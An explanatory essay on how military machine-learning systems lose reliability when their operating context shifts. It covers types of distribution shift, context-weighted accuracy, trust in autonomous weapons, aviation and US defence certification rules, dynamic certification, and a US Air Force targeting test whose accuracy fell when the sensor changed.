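# Whether Military Machine-Learning Systems Stay Reliable When Their Operating Context Changes

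## What a reliability figure assumes about the operating context

Military machine-learning systems are weapons, sensors and analysis tools whose behaviour is learned from examples rather than written as rules by a programmer. Armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in aerial imagery, flag hostile traffic on computer networks, guide drones and propose targets. Before a system enters service, its developers and testers measure how often it is right, usually on images or records set aside for the purpose. The result is a reliability figure, such as 95% accuracy. Armed forces then use the system in a different place and at a different time, often against people who want it to fail.

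Whether a test figure still holds in the field depends on the context, meaning the conditions of use that affect a system's performance, such as the sensor, the terrain, the season, the enemy's behaviour and the mix of objects in view. Anyone who applies a test figure to field use relies on the context stability assumption, which is that the contextual features the system's performance depends on are the same in use as they were in training and testing. Other conditions can change. A recogniser that works from heat signatures may lose no accuracy when an army repaints its tanks, but may lose a great deal when the engines are cold. The accuracy figure does not show which features matter. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concludes that an autonomous system cannot always be expected to repeat in real use what it achieved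 in testing, and that some of its failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

### How a classifier gets its accuracy figure

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a simple case. Developers gather many images of military tanks, military trucks and civilian school buses, and each image carries a label with the right answer. Training is then a matter of optimisation. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an image turns into an output, so that the outputs match the labels more and more often. (Kuntz adds that the model should also have an "other" class, since it is likely to meet vehicles that are none of the three.)

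A model's error on its training images is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones. A sufficiently flexible model can nearly memorise the training set, and past a certain point, further gains on that set make it worse on new images, a problem called overfitting. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, describes the standard remedy. Developers withhold part of their training data, typically 10–20%, and use it to choose among candidate models. A separate evaluator holds a test set that the developers never see. The finished model's accuracy is the share of those test images it labels correctly. Once a developer has tuned a model against the test set, that set counts as training data, and a valid evaluation needs a new one.

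The figure estimates the error rate over the whole data distribution, meaning every input and label that could occur, each weighted by its probability. That rate can't be computed from a finite sample, but if the test images are drawn at random from the distribution, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of it. Because the estimate is justified entirely by random sampling, it supports conclusions only about the population sampled, just as a random poll of Ohio voters supports conclusions only about Ohio voters.

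A bigger sample from the same distribution doesn't show how a model will perform on a different one either. If a model scores 89.5% on 1,000 test images, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.9 percentage points either way; with 100,000 images it would be about 0.2. Both margins apply only to accuracy on the distribution that the evaluators sampled, so if the model is used in other conditions, the narrower margin may only make the estimate look more precise than it is. Brown and colleagues likewise distinguish between adding samples, which reduces random variation in the estimate, and adding more diverse samples, which reduces its bias. They describe the bias that comes from misjudging the range of conditions, or how likely each one is, as "difficult to quantify". They think defence evaluators are badly placed to quantify it because contested environments limit what anyone can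 know about the true distribution in advance.

This matters more to some users than to others. Kuntz distinguishes between the soldier, who needs to know whether an algorithm will identify an enemy tank and only an enemy tank in one battle on one day, and the command centre, which has to predict accuracy in a use that nobody has fully specified yet. A test figure comes closer to meeting the soldier's need, provided conditions that day resemble the test, but it is at best a starting point for the command centre. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that testers, operators and program offices keep revising the metrics together.

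### Two senses of "stable"

A fixed model, meaning one that changes only when people replace it, can still lose much of its accuracy in use. Accuracy depends on both the model and the data it receives, and fixing the model does not keep the data the same. A printed tide table for one harbour, for example, is wrong for the next harbour a ship visits. Calling a system "stable" can therefore mislead, because the word may mean that the model's structure and parameters are as they were at release, or that its accuracy in use stays at the level the testers found.

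A model whose parameters are fixed at release is easier to certify, largely because last year's tests are still evidence about the model now in service. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets its requirements within a stated range of conditions. If a model keeps learning in operation, its parameters change after release, so earlier tests were run on a different version of it. This learning is meant to keep performance steady as the data change, but it may not.

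### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. Statisticians sort such differences by what changes. Write X for the input, such as an image, and Y for its correct label. P(X) is then the distribution of inputs, P(Y) the share of each class, P(Y|X) the probability of each label given the input, and P(X|Y) the range of appearances within a class. The full distribution splits in two equivalent ways:

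P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relationship between inputs and outputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. In an example from Kuntz, developers train a model to find Russian army camps using photographs of winter exercises held under bare trees. The invasion then comes in spring, when the trees are in leaf and the tanks are well camouflaged.

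Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, experienced soldiers label everyday objects in villages full of guerrillas and correctly mark many of them as suspect. A model trained on those labels is then used in a village where guerrillas use very few such objects.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now has a different correct label. For example, if an enemy army starts moving its troops in school buses, the correct label for a picture of a school bus changes from "civilian" to "military".

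Kuntz does not use these three names, but traces all of the cases to a mismatch between the training data and the world. That is a fair account of their origin, but the three shifts need different repairs. After a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct and the developers need pictures of the new conditions. After a label shift, they may need no new pictures, only a good estimate of the new class shares, which they can use to reset the alarm threshold. Concept shift is harder to repair because some of the old labels have become false, so more data of the old sort would reinforce the model's errors. Kuntz suggests training on several kinds of sensor reading at once, since an object with the shape, metal content and heat signature of a Russian tank probably is one. That should help a good deal with camouflage, but it does not help to identify which side a tank belongs to when both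 armies drive Russian tanks, a complication Kuntz also raises.

Real changes of context usually mix kinds of shift, and covariate shift often occurs with label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats both as special cases of a single form, in which an example's weight in use, relative to its weight in the original data, is the product of one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label. Any succession of covariate and label shifts has this form. A unit that moves from winter into spring, and from a sector full of tanks to a quiet one, has gone through both, and the drop in accuracy alone will not show how much each contributed. The school buses do not fit the form, because a factor that depends only on the label would have to raise the odds of "military" by the same proportion for every kind of input, and the enemy changed only how it used buses.

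Under label shift, P(Y|X) usually changes too, since by Bayes' rule it equals P(X|Y) × P(Y) / P(X). A blurred shape that was probably a tank in a sector full of tanks is probably something else where tanks are rare. Label shift still differs from concept shift because each class looks the same as before. It is also hard to define "the same input" once the inputs have changed, because a winter archive has no exact match for a spring photograph. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this with optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The paper then defines concept shift by how much the label probabilities differ within the pairs. This difference can be estimated, but only with correct labels for the new data, which may arrive late or never in a war.

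### Accuracy as a sum over contexts

How much does a change of context cost? A useful way to find out is to treat the data as a mixture. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, model each example as the result of two draws: first a context, then an input and label from the distribution that belongs to that context. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

overall accuracy in use = sum over all contexts of (share of the context in use) × (accuracy in that context)

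Take an invented example. A vehicle recogniser is right 95% of the time in desert and 40% of the time in snow. Its evaluators test it on a mix of 90% desert and 10% snow:

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5%

The army then sends it north, where 20% of the images show desert-like ground and 80% show snow:

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 40% = 51%

The model's parameters and its accuracy in each terrain have not changed. The entire 38.5-point loss comes from the change in each terrain's share of the average. Every ten percentage points of share that shift from desert to snow lower overall accuracy by 5.5 points. An evaluator could have calculated this before deployment from the separate accuracy figures for desert and snow, but not from the 89.5% alone.

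So the easiest precaution is to report accuracy by context. Brown and colleagues recommend scoring a model on subsets of the test set for this reason, even where the likelihood of each condition is uncertain, and they want evaluators to tell operators which conditions they tested. Evaluators can also drop the weights and judge a model by its worst context, as Ghosal and colleagues do, which would give the invented recogniser a score of 40%. This standard is harsh, but it is the right one for a system that might spend an entire campaign in the snow.

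If a context never appeared in the test, its contribution to overall accuracy is unknown. Suppose 30% of use falls in untested terrain and accuracy is 95% in the rest. The tested part contributes 66.5 percentage points and the untested part could add between 0 and 30, so overall accuracy lies between 66.5% and 96.5%, and the test data cannot narrow that range. Accuracy can also change within a tested context, because people choose how to define contexts and a broad category can cover very different conditions. For example, "snow" might mean a light dusting in the test and a blizzard in use.

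Brown and colleagues also ask evaluators to test on data that deliberately differ from the training data, such as data from a new sensor or with a new threat, and to plot the error rate against the distance between the training and test distributions. They would accept a slightly higher error on the original test set if the error rose slowly as that distance grew. The advice is sound, but the curve covers only the changes that evaluators thought to test.

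Ghosal and colleagues attribute large differences in accuracy between contexts to the features a model relies on, and they give an example from driving. When the car in the next lane brakes at a pedestrian crossing, that is evidence of a pedestrian the driver cannot see. When it brakes elsewhere, it may only be about to turn. A model trained always to ignore the neighbouring car is dangerous at the crossing, and one trained always to copy it is dangerous everywhere else. Much earlier work on robustness tried to divide features permanently into reliable and spurious ones, but the example shows why such a division may not exist. Similarly, the background of an image is often misleading but is useful when something hides part of the object.

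Ghosal and colleagues had people mark which features mattered in a small fraction of the training examples. A first model learned to predict the relevant features, and a second learned to rely on those alone. Performance improved by around 15% in simulated control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% on recorded traffic from autonomous vehicles. These gains apply to contexts that the training data contain, and the researchers say they do not consider extrapolation to new ones. The method might therefore help a recogniser trained on too few examples of snow, but it offers no assurance that a recogniser trained without any would be reliable in snow.

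### When targets become rare

Overall accuracy can also stay level while a system becomes nearly useless. In a second invented example, this time of label shift, a detector raises an alarm for 90% of real targets and, wrongly, for 5% of everything else. Those two rates stay fixed, but the share of targets among the objects it scans changes.

| Per 10,000 objects | Targets are 10% | Targets are 1% |
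|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Other objects | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

An operator who had learned that two alarms in three were real now faces about eleven false alarms for every two real ones. Overall accuracy has risen slightly, because the detector is better at correctly ignoring harmless objects than at catching targets, and there are now more harmless objects. The false-alarm rate would have to fall elevenfold, from 5% to about 0.45%, to bring the share of correct alarms back to 67%.

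No single image in this example looks odd, so out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in training, would have little to flag. The system would also be poorly calibrated, because a stated confidence that matched the old share of correct alarms would now be far too high. Kuntz describes a possible consequence in the village example, where a tired or inexperienced unit arrives expecting guerrilla equipment in every house because the algorithm applies a pattern from other villages. Kuntz warns that the result could be lethal.

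### Trust in known contexts and trust in new ones

Soldiers mostly do not do calculations like these. They either come to trust a piece of equipment or they don't, and the context stability assumption matters again when we ask what that trust is based on. *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, *Journal of Military Ethics*, 2018) distinguishes two types of trust. One depends only on judging that the trusted thing is predictable or reliable, and it suits any kind of artefact. The other is interpersonal and depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions.

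*How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the slides of a talk by Roff and Danks, ties the distinction between "thin" and "thick" trust to context. Thin trust means knowing what the trusted party will do and holds only in known contexts, while thick trust means knowing why and extends to new ones. Soldiers need only thin trust in a vehicle or a rifle, where any "why" is purely mechanical. They need thick trust in one another because battlefield contexts change fast and training cannot cover them all.

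Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a formula in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*. Trust is a weighted sum of two terms, one for past reliability and one for knowledge of the other party. They borrow an illustration from Roff and Danks, in which a driver trusts the car to start in the morning without knowing how it works. When there is no history, the reliability term is zero and only the knowledge term remains. The model assumes that the one who trusts can tell when the history has stopped applying, but the detector's operator in the example above has a long history and no obvious sign that it is out of date.

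Roff and Danks consider weapons that would operate in fast-changing contexts, probably in the near future. These weapons would select and engage targets without human intervention, respond to changes in context and plan beyond the immediate goal. Roff and Danks argue that such a weapon is too unpredictable for thin trust. Thick trust is not possible either, because soldiers are unlikely to know why the weapon acts as it does, and human notions of belief and desire may not apply to it. They call it a paradox that more autonomy brings less trust. They suggest three remedies, which a military could combine: giving each system a specialist handler, as is done with military animals; training the system together with the whole unit; and using a development and acquisition process that leaves everyone understanding what the weapon is for.

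The argument applies only in part to a fixed image classifier, which is much simpler and has no reasons to understand. But it does rely on particular features, and knowing them can partly substitute for knowing reasons. A crew that knows its recogniser depends on engine heat can expect it to have trouble with a tank that has stood cold all night, even if no one tested that case. Without such knowledge, the crew has only thin trust, which doesn't extend beyond the tested contexts.

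Wood (2026) is more hopeful in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, arguing that trust does not require transparency, since people trust one another, and their dogs, without knowing how their minds work. On this view, an opaque system that keeps working as testers add conditions earns a reputation for reliability, and a soldier who handles it regularly learns to sense when it is about to go wrong. The claim about reputation is right, and amounts to thin trust over a wider range of contexts. The claim about the soldier is less secure, because a handler's sense of the system also comes from experience in particular places, and there is no obvious reason it should carry over to a new theatre any better than the model does.

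People do not always trust a system less when there is less evidence that it is reliable. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a machine's ability to learn and adapt may undermine soldiers' trust, as Roff and Danks expect. It also reports that people tend to overtrust highly complex systems and to rely most on a machine's recommendations when under stress. Kuntz recounts an experiment in which a robot was showing visitors around a building when the fire alarm went off. The overwhelming majority followed the robot into smoky corridors and ignored the clearly marked exits beside them.

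Someone has to check the context before relying on the machine. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks said that the field had been good at building systems that are highly reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that can tell which context they are in or notice that it has changed. Danks would give that job to a person, who looks at the system and its surroundings and makes a go/no-go decision before the mission starts. That may be enough for a missile with a flight time of minutes. Danks's harder case is the loitering weapon, which can stay in the air for long periods with no human oversight while the conditions that the person approved keep changing.

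## Certifying a network that no longer changes

Before anyone can make a go/no-go decision about a mission, an authority has to decide that the system is fit for service. Civil aviation is a useful example of how to do this, because its regulators demand evidence about any software that could endanger an aircraft, and military aviation commonly adapts civil standards. Civil aviation engineers have concentrated on neural networks that stop changing before they enter service.

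### The evidence NASA's engineers recommend

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation industry on what a developer should have to show. They focus mainly on static feedforward networks trained offline by supervised learning. A feedforward network passes information one way, from input to output. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answer, and offline training uses a complete data set. A static network is a fixed model, whose structure and parameters stay the same in service.

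They state this scope without arguing for it. They come closest to giving a reason in a footnote, where they note that developers typically find it convenient to train offline first and later replace the whole static model with a new one built from data gathered in service. Still, each restriction makes the network easier to test or audit. A feedforward network has no memory of earlier inputs, so testers can present inputs in any order. Supervised learning supplies correct answers to score against, and offline training leaves a finished dataset that an auditor can inspect. Because the network is static, testers examine the same network that later flies.

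Even so, such a network is harder to check than ordinary software. Engineers can trace conventional code back to the requirement it serves, but they can't readily do this for a network that recognises runways, because its behaviour comes from a large set of labelled pictures rather than from code that describes a runway. Agogino and colleagues therefore treat the data as a form of requirements, and much of the evidence they want is about the data.

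The developer first describes the operational design domain, aviation's term for the conditions that designers intend a component to handle. The domain consists of parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and air temperature, each with a permitted range. The data must then cover the parameters and their valid combinations, in the proportions that occur in the real environment, and have correct labels. Once tests show that the component meets its requirements across the permitted ranges, those ranges become its operating envelope.

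Certifying the model requires separate evidence about its generalisation gap, which is the difference between its performance in use and its performance on the training data. Nobody knows how the model will perform in use before release, so developers estimate this with test data. They measure the gap on the trained model, on the finished version, and again after engineers have converted that version to run on the aircraft's hardware. The conversion may remove unused nodes and connections, so even a fixed model can change slightly before it enters service.

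The model should also be robust, meaning that it keeps its intended behaviour when an input varies within stated bounds. Software can sometimes prove that no input within a small region around a given image will change the model's answer, but large networks are still hard to analyse in this way. If the model can't perform well on some inputs, the software around it has to keep those inputs from reaching it. A runtime monitor may also hand control to a better-understood backup, though the monitor can miss a change. Agogino and colleagues leave open how much of this evidence is enough, and how the amount should rise with the danger of a failure.

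An operator can therefore check the context stability assumption by comparing today's altitude, light and weather with the written ranges. But the check covers only the parameters that somebody thought to write down, and Agogino and colleagues count an incomplete design domain among the main sources of unfamiliar inputs. They expect the problem to be common because conditions in use rarely match those of development exactly.

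A hypothetical military example shows how narrow the written ranges can be. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a 2025 paper by Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, sketches a network that would find the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during aerial refuelling. The requirements cover two aircraft, the F-15 and the F-16, and a tanker flying over sea or desert under a clear or cloudy sky. The sky conditions are then refined into sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. Night, forest and snow are not included. Real images do not cover even this limited range, so the developers would have to generate synthetic ones. A learning algorithm may exploit errors in the simulator that produces them and then do worse in the real world.

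Each lighting condition makes up 25% of both the training data and the data used to test generalisation. Balancing training data is useful because a model trained on few examples of a class may learn to ignore it. But as Agogino and colleagues point out, a balanced data set is a biased sample because real conditions are not balanced. If the test set is balanced too, the score weights each condition equally. For a tanker crew that refuels mostly on cloudy afternoons, the accuracy for cloudy afternoons is more useful than this average.

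### Where the standards stood in 2026

The main industry standard in preparation starts from a similar restriction. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that it will at first cover offline supervised learning. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE International have worked together on machine learning in aircraft since 2019. Their standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The same month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

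That date has since slipped. The web page of EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible for the standard, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans a separate paper for mid-2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That paper may not settle how to certify models that keep learning in operation, because a model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and stop learning before it is used.

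Regulators have moved at a similar pace. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published early guidance on machine learning that assists or works alongside people, and in 2025 it was planning to turn this guidance into rules, starting with non-binding ones. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

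The rules are less settled for European military aviation, because EASA's legislation excludes military aircraft and each country regulates its own. The European Defence Agency maintains a common set of airworthiness criteria, and a working group it leads has published a white paper on trustworthy AI for defence. De Cacqueray and colleagues think that EASA's specifications may not be enough for military use, and that military authorities may have to write their own standards on matters such as robustness in combat.

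### Why a fixed function is easier to certify

The case for certifying fixed models is not specific to aircraft. A model with its parameters set is a function that assigns an output to every possible input. When a tester presents an input and records the output, the result applies only to that function, and not to a different one that runs on the same aircraft under the same name.

If the network stays fixed, the results of all its tests can be combined. When a system completes n independent trials, in conditions typical of its use, without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous failure is below roughly 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is 0.1%. But if the system updates itself after every 300 trials, each version has been tested only 300 times, so the limit for each is 1%, ten times higher for the same total amount of testing.

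Faults are also easier to investigate, because an engineer can feed the recorded input to the same f, get the same wrong output and try a repair. The system has to save the original image for this, since driving the same tank past the same camera may not reproduce the fault. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), very small differences in the input can change some models' output sharply, and testers may be unable to recreate an input exactly.

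A fixed model also makes it easier to track which version each drone carries. Every drone in a fleet can carry the same file, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them, but it is clear what needs repair. If a hundred drones each learn from their own flights, there may soon be a hundred functions to test, and a repair that works for one may not suit another.

If the function does change, earlier results may still help bound the new version's error rate. When the old and new versions give different answers on a share d of inputs, their error rates differ by at most d. If the old version was wrong on 5% of inputs and the new one disagrees with it on 2%, the new one is wrong on between 3% and 7%. Testers can estimate d without knowing the right answers by running both versions on the same images. This bound is useful for ordinary accuracy but nearly useless for rare, dangerous failures. If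 the old version failed dangerously on fewer than 0.1% of inputs, the same 2% disagreement would show only that the new one does so on fewer than 2.1%, because every disagreement might be a dangerous failure.

The argument is valid, but every step assumes that the inputs keep coming from the same distribution. Three thousand desert trials without a failure put no upper limit on the failure rate in snow. Because the model is fixed, its test results stay true for as long as it is in service, but they can stop being relevant as soon as it moves to a different environment.

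Test results are also harder to generalize for a learned model than for ordinary machinery. An aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with altitude and speed, so engineers can test a few points and estimate performance between them, using physics to predict exceptions such as speeds near Mach 1. A learned model's failures may be scattered throughout its operating range, usually with no theory to predict where. The Department of Defense concludes that standard test designs, which interpolate between test points, tend to make such a model look more predictable than it is. It wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to search for the worst cases.

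Changes elsewhere in the system, such as a new camera or a different method of image compression, can also alter the inputs to a network whose parameters stay fixed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the whole system will behave correctly, or fail safely, under distribution shift. A fixed model may also be replaced, and an army that issues a new one every month has to do much of the testing that a learning system would need, although it can finish the tests before each release.

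### What evidence survives a change

The model and its context can each stay the same or change, which gives four combinations.

| | Context stays as tested | Context changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed model** | Old results apply, and new ones add to them | Old results are still true of the model but may not apply; evaluators can reweight results for conditions they tested separately |
| **Learning in operation** | Old results describe an earlier version; the test set is still good | Old results describe an earlier version in other conditions; only safeguards and test methods that never relied on them survive |

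Certification is easiest when neither the model nor its operating context changes, but this combination is the rarest in war. A network that inspects engine parts under the same lamp every day comes close to it.

When the context of a fixed model changes, whether its earlier test results still apply depends on the kind of shift. Evaluators who scored each terrain separately can reweight the scores to match the new mix, as in the desert-and-snow example, but they can't do this for terrain they never tested. After a concept shift, a high score on the old test set may even be evidence that the model is less reliable.

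The usual reason to let a model learn in operation is that the world changes, so there is less reason to do it when the context is steady. But the model may still keep learning, and it may get worse. Testers can check by rerunning the old test set, provided none of it has leaked into the new training data. Lawyers who review new weapons have the same difficulty as testers, because they too approved an earlier version of the model.

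If the model and its operating context change at once, the accuracy figure alone is hard to interpret. Suppose a model scored 90% in the old conditions and its updated version scores 82% in the new ones. If a frozen copy of the original scores 70% on the same new data, then the change of context lowered accuracy by 20 points and learning recovered 12. Without the frozen copy, nobody can tell whether learning helped. The comparison also requires correctly labelled data from the new conditions. The only safeguards that carry over without new data are those that never depended on the learned function, such as a limit on a drone's fuel or a switch that disconnects its weapon.

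### What US defence rules require

American rules on autonomous weapons address both kinds of change, at least on paper. The main policy, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from 2012 and was revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision left this definition almost unchanged.

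If a weapon's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, the directive calls for new tests to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. A weapon that has passed senior review also needs another if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. This rule is sensible because it treats a large change of context much like a change to the weapon itself. However, it depends on people noticing the change and judging whether it is substantial.

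The Department of Defense describes two senior reviews in its guidebook. Before formal development begins, a panel checks that the design allows commanders to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target. The panel also checks that there are plans to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it. Before fielding, reviewers check that the testing was adequate and complete, and that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The need for fast correction conflicts with the need to retest, because every correction to a learned model produces a new function.

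The review requirement has gaps. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the department can waive either or both reviews in cases of urgent military need, when contexts are likely to be changing fastest. Software that only recommends targets to a person also falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage anything itself. That definition was still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update, arguing that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

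The 2023 revision also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit. Scharre (2023) identified this as new and linked it to the spread of deep learning since the original directive. Understanding a system could also help crews recognise when a change of context matters, as with the recogniser that depends on engine heat. The guidebook recommends that developers write "model cards" and "data cards", short documents that record a model's intended uses, known weaknesses and data sources. The department's Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of checklists from 2023, also covers monitoring after release.

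The Department of Defense guidebook says little about systems that learn in operation. It tells testers to allow for performance that varies over time, and to make sure that regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one did, cover the worst case as well as the average. Covering the worst case is demanding because finding it takes a deliberate search, in which testers use each result to choose the next test. An update may remove old failures and create new ones elsewhere, so a model that updated itself every night would need a new search after each update.

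### A standard needs a context

All these rules assume that somebody can specify the context. London and Danks had already questioned this for self-driving cars in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which argues that performance standards make sense only for a well-defined context. A regulator can set a stopping distance for brakes at a given speed on a given road surface, because everyone knows what brakes are for. Cruise control also depends on whether the road is suitable, but the driver judges that. An autonomous vehicle takes over this judgement. It has to identify its situation, often one that nobody could have listed in advance, and then choose how to behave. London and Danks doubt that a conventional standard for this ability is possible.

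They set out seven questions that such a standard would need to have answered:

- Is the set of contexts closed, or can new ones turn up?
- Does each context have features that identify it, and how reliable are they?
- How sensitive are those features to ordinary changes within one environment, such as heavier traffic?
- Do the same features identify the same contexts in a different environment?
- Can the sensors detect them in all conditions?
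- Once the vehicle has settled on a context and a function, how reliably does it behave as it should?
- If it gets the context wrong, how quickly and safely can it recover?

Freezing a model's parameters does not answer any of these. But the objection is weaker against a simple image classifier than against a weapon that chooses its own behaviour. The classifier is closer to cruise control because people can name the conditions, test it in them and check before each use that they still hold. This approach breaks down when nobody can do the checking, as with a weapon that loiters for hours.

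London and Danks propose changing the unit of regulatory approval to an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software and an explicit account of the intended contexts, including how much variation the vehicle should cope with and how it should behave. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots would be one ensemble, and an identical truck that delivers to any address in a city would be another, which would need its own approval. On this view, a model sent to a new theatre has to be certified again as part of a new ensemble, even if its code hasn't changed.

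Approval would come in stages, as it does for new drugs. Early-phase testing uses simulation and controlled sites to find out where the vehicle fails. Transitional testing moves to real settings under close supervision, starting with easy conditions and working up to hard ones. Confirmatory testing then measures reliability in ordinary use, at first with engineers on hand. Testers have to seek out particular conditions rather than just accumulate mileage. London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative, because it leaves out where the miles were driven. They accept that their system would slow some development and involve testing on members of the public who never agreed to take part.

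### Approval that grows and shrinks

Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. Under dynamic certification, an authority approves a system for particular uses in particular contexts, and revises the list of approved pairs as evidence comes in. They acknowledge that a system that keeps learning seems to leave testers without a stable model to test. They propose maintaining a simpler mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, with explicit parameters for whatever is uncertain, and refining it as test results arrive.

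Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its radio link. An incident occurs if a ground robot is in the same location while the drone is down. At each step the drone loses its link with probability p1, and once down it regains the link with probability p2. The designers know neither value at first, so they might assume the two are equal. On that assumption, the best flight plan delivers the package without incident at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that p1 and p2 differ, the designers go back to early-phase testing and repeat the analysis with separate parameters.

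The assumption seems to matter because the robot has more opportunities to run into the drone when the drone spends more time on the ground. In the long run, a drone that switches between flying and waiting in this way spends p1/(p1 + p2) of its time on the ground. If the two probabilities are equal, this is one half, whatever their value. If p1 is 0.15 and p2 is 0.05, it is three quarters.

The analysis can also produce a condition for approval, for example that p1 must not exceed 0.15. A drone with the same software might meet this condition in a suburb and fail it in a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal, so approval would depend on conditions that people can measure in each place. The designers could fit a better radio or ask for more signal towers. They could also have the drone fly between rooftops where it can land safely. Its success would then no longer depend on p1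 or p2, though it may have to wait a long time for a clear path.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests that once a use and context have been approved, developers need only document and test the parameters that changed and run regression tests to check that earlier guarantees still hold. This is plausible when the parameter is the chance of losing a radio link, but much less so for the parameters inside a neural network, because retraining can alter millions of them at once and they generally have no straightforward interpretation. A fixed model is therefore an advantage under dynamic certification too, because test results from the suburb still describe the network that the drone uses in the city.

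Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, describe a drone that starts with permission to fly in rural areas by day and later earns permission to fly at night or in more populated areas. The authority can restrict or withdraw these permissions if the drone's performance declines or a new risk is found.

### From roads to weapons

Much of this applies to weapons. Armed forces decide where their equipment goes, and they have test ranges and trained crews. A commander who may use a system only in approved conditions is in a similar position to a doctor prescribing a drug. An approval limited to "desert, daylight, these six types of vehicle" is easier to apply in the field than an accuracy figure alone, because a crew can see when those conditions are no longer met.

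Gathering the evidence step by step is harder. A car company can run its cars in one suburb, watch for a year and then expand to the next, but an army may have no way to expand in stages before a war. It can't observe most of its enemy's jamming, decoys and camouflage in peacetime, because the enemy has good reason to hide them. Exercises help, but they rely on the army's own guesses about what the enemy will do. Much of the confirmatory stage would then take place during the war, when the pressure to skip stages is greatest.

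The results would also be harder to collect. There is usually a witness when a delivery robot hits someone, but if a recogniser mistakes a civilian truck for a military one and a missile destroys it, perhaps nobody can reach the site to check. The authority may then keep approving a system whose failures it never hears about. The enemy may also react to the approval itself, for example by moving at night if it learns that a system works only by day.

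Withdrawing approval is not always safe. A delivery drone can land and many weapons can hold their fire, but an air-defence system that holds its fire may let a missile through. An authority that narrows the system's operating envelope during an attack therefore trades one danger for another. The ethical problem that London and Danks raised is also worse here, because the people who bear the risk of each new context may be civilians in another country, with no regulator to act for them.

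An armed force can prepare for some of this in peacetime. It can decide which changes would require suspending an approval and who has the authority to suspend it. It can also have analysts ready to label a few hundred images from the first days of fighting, so that it has at least a rough estimate of the network's accuracy in that war.

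## Target recognition tests in which the viewing angle changed

In a US Air Force test, a target recogniser's accuracy fell sharply when its context changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the experimental missile-finding program in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first processed data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

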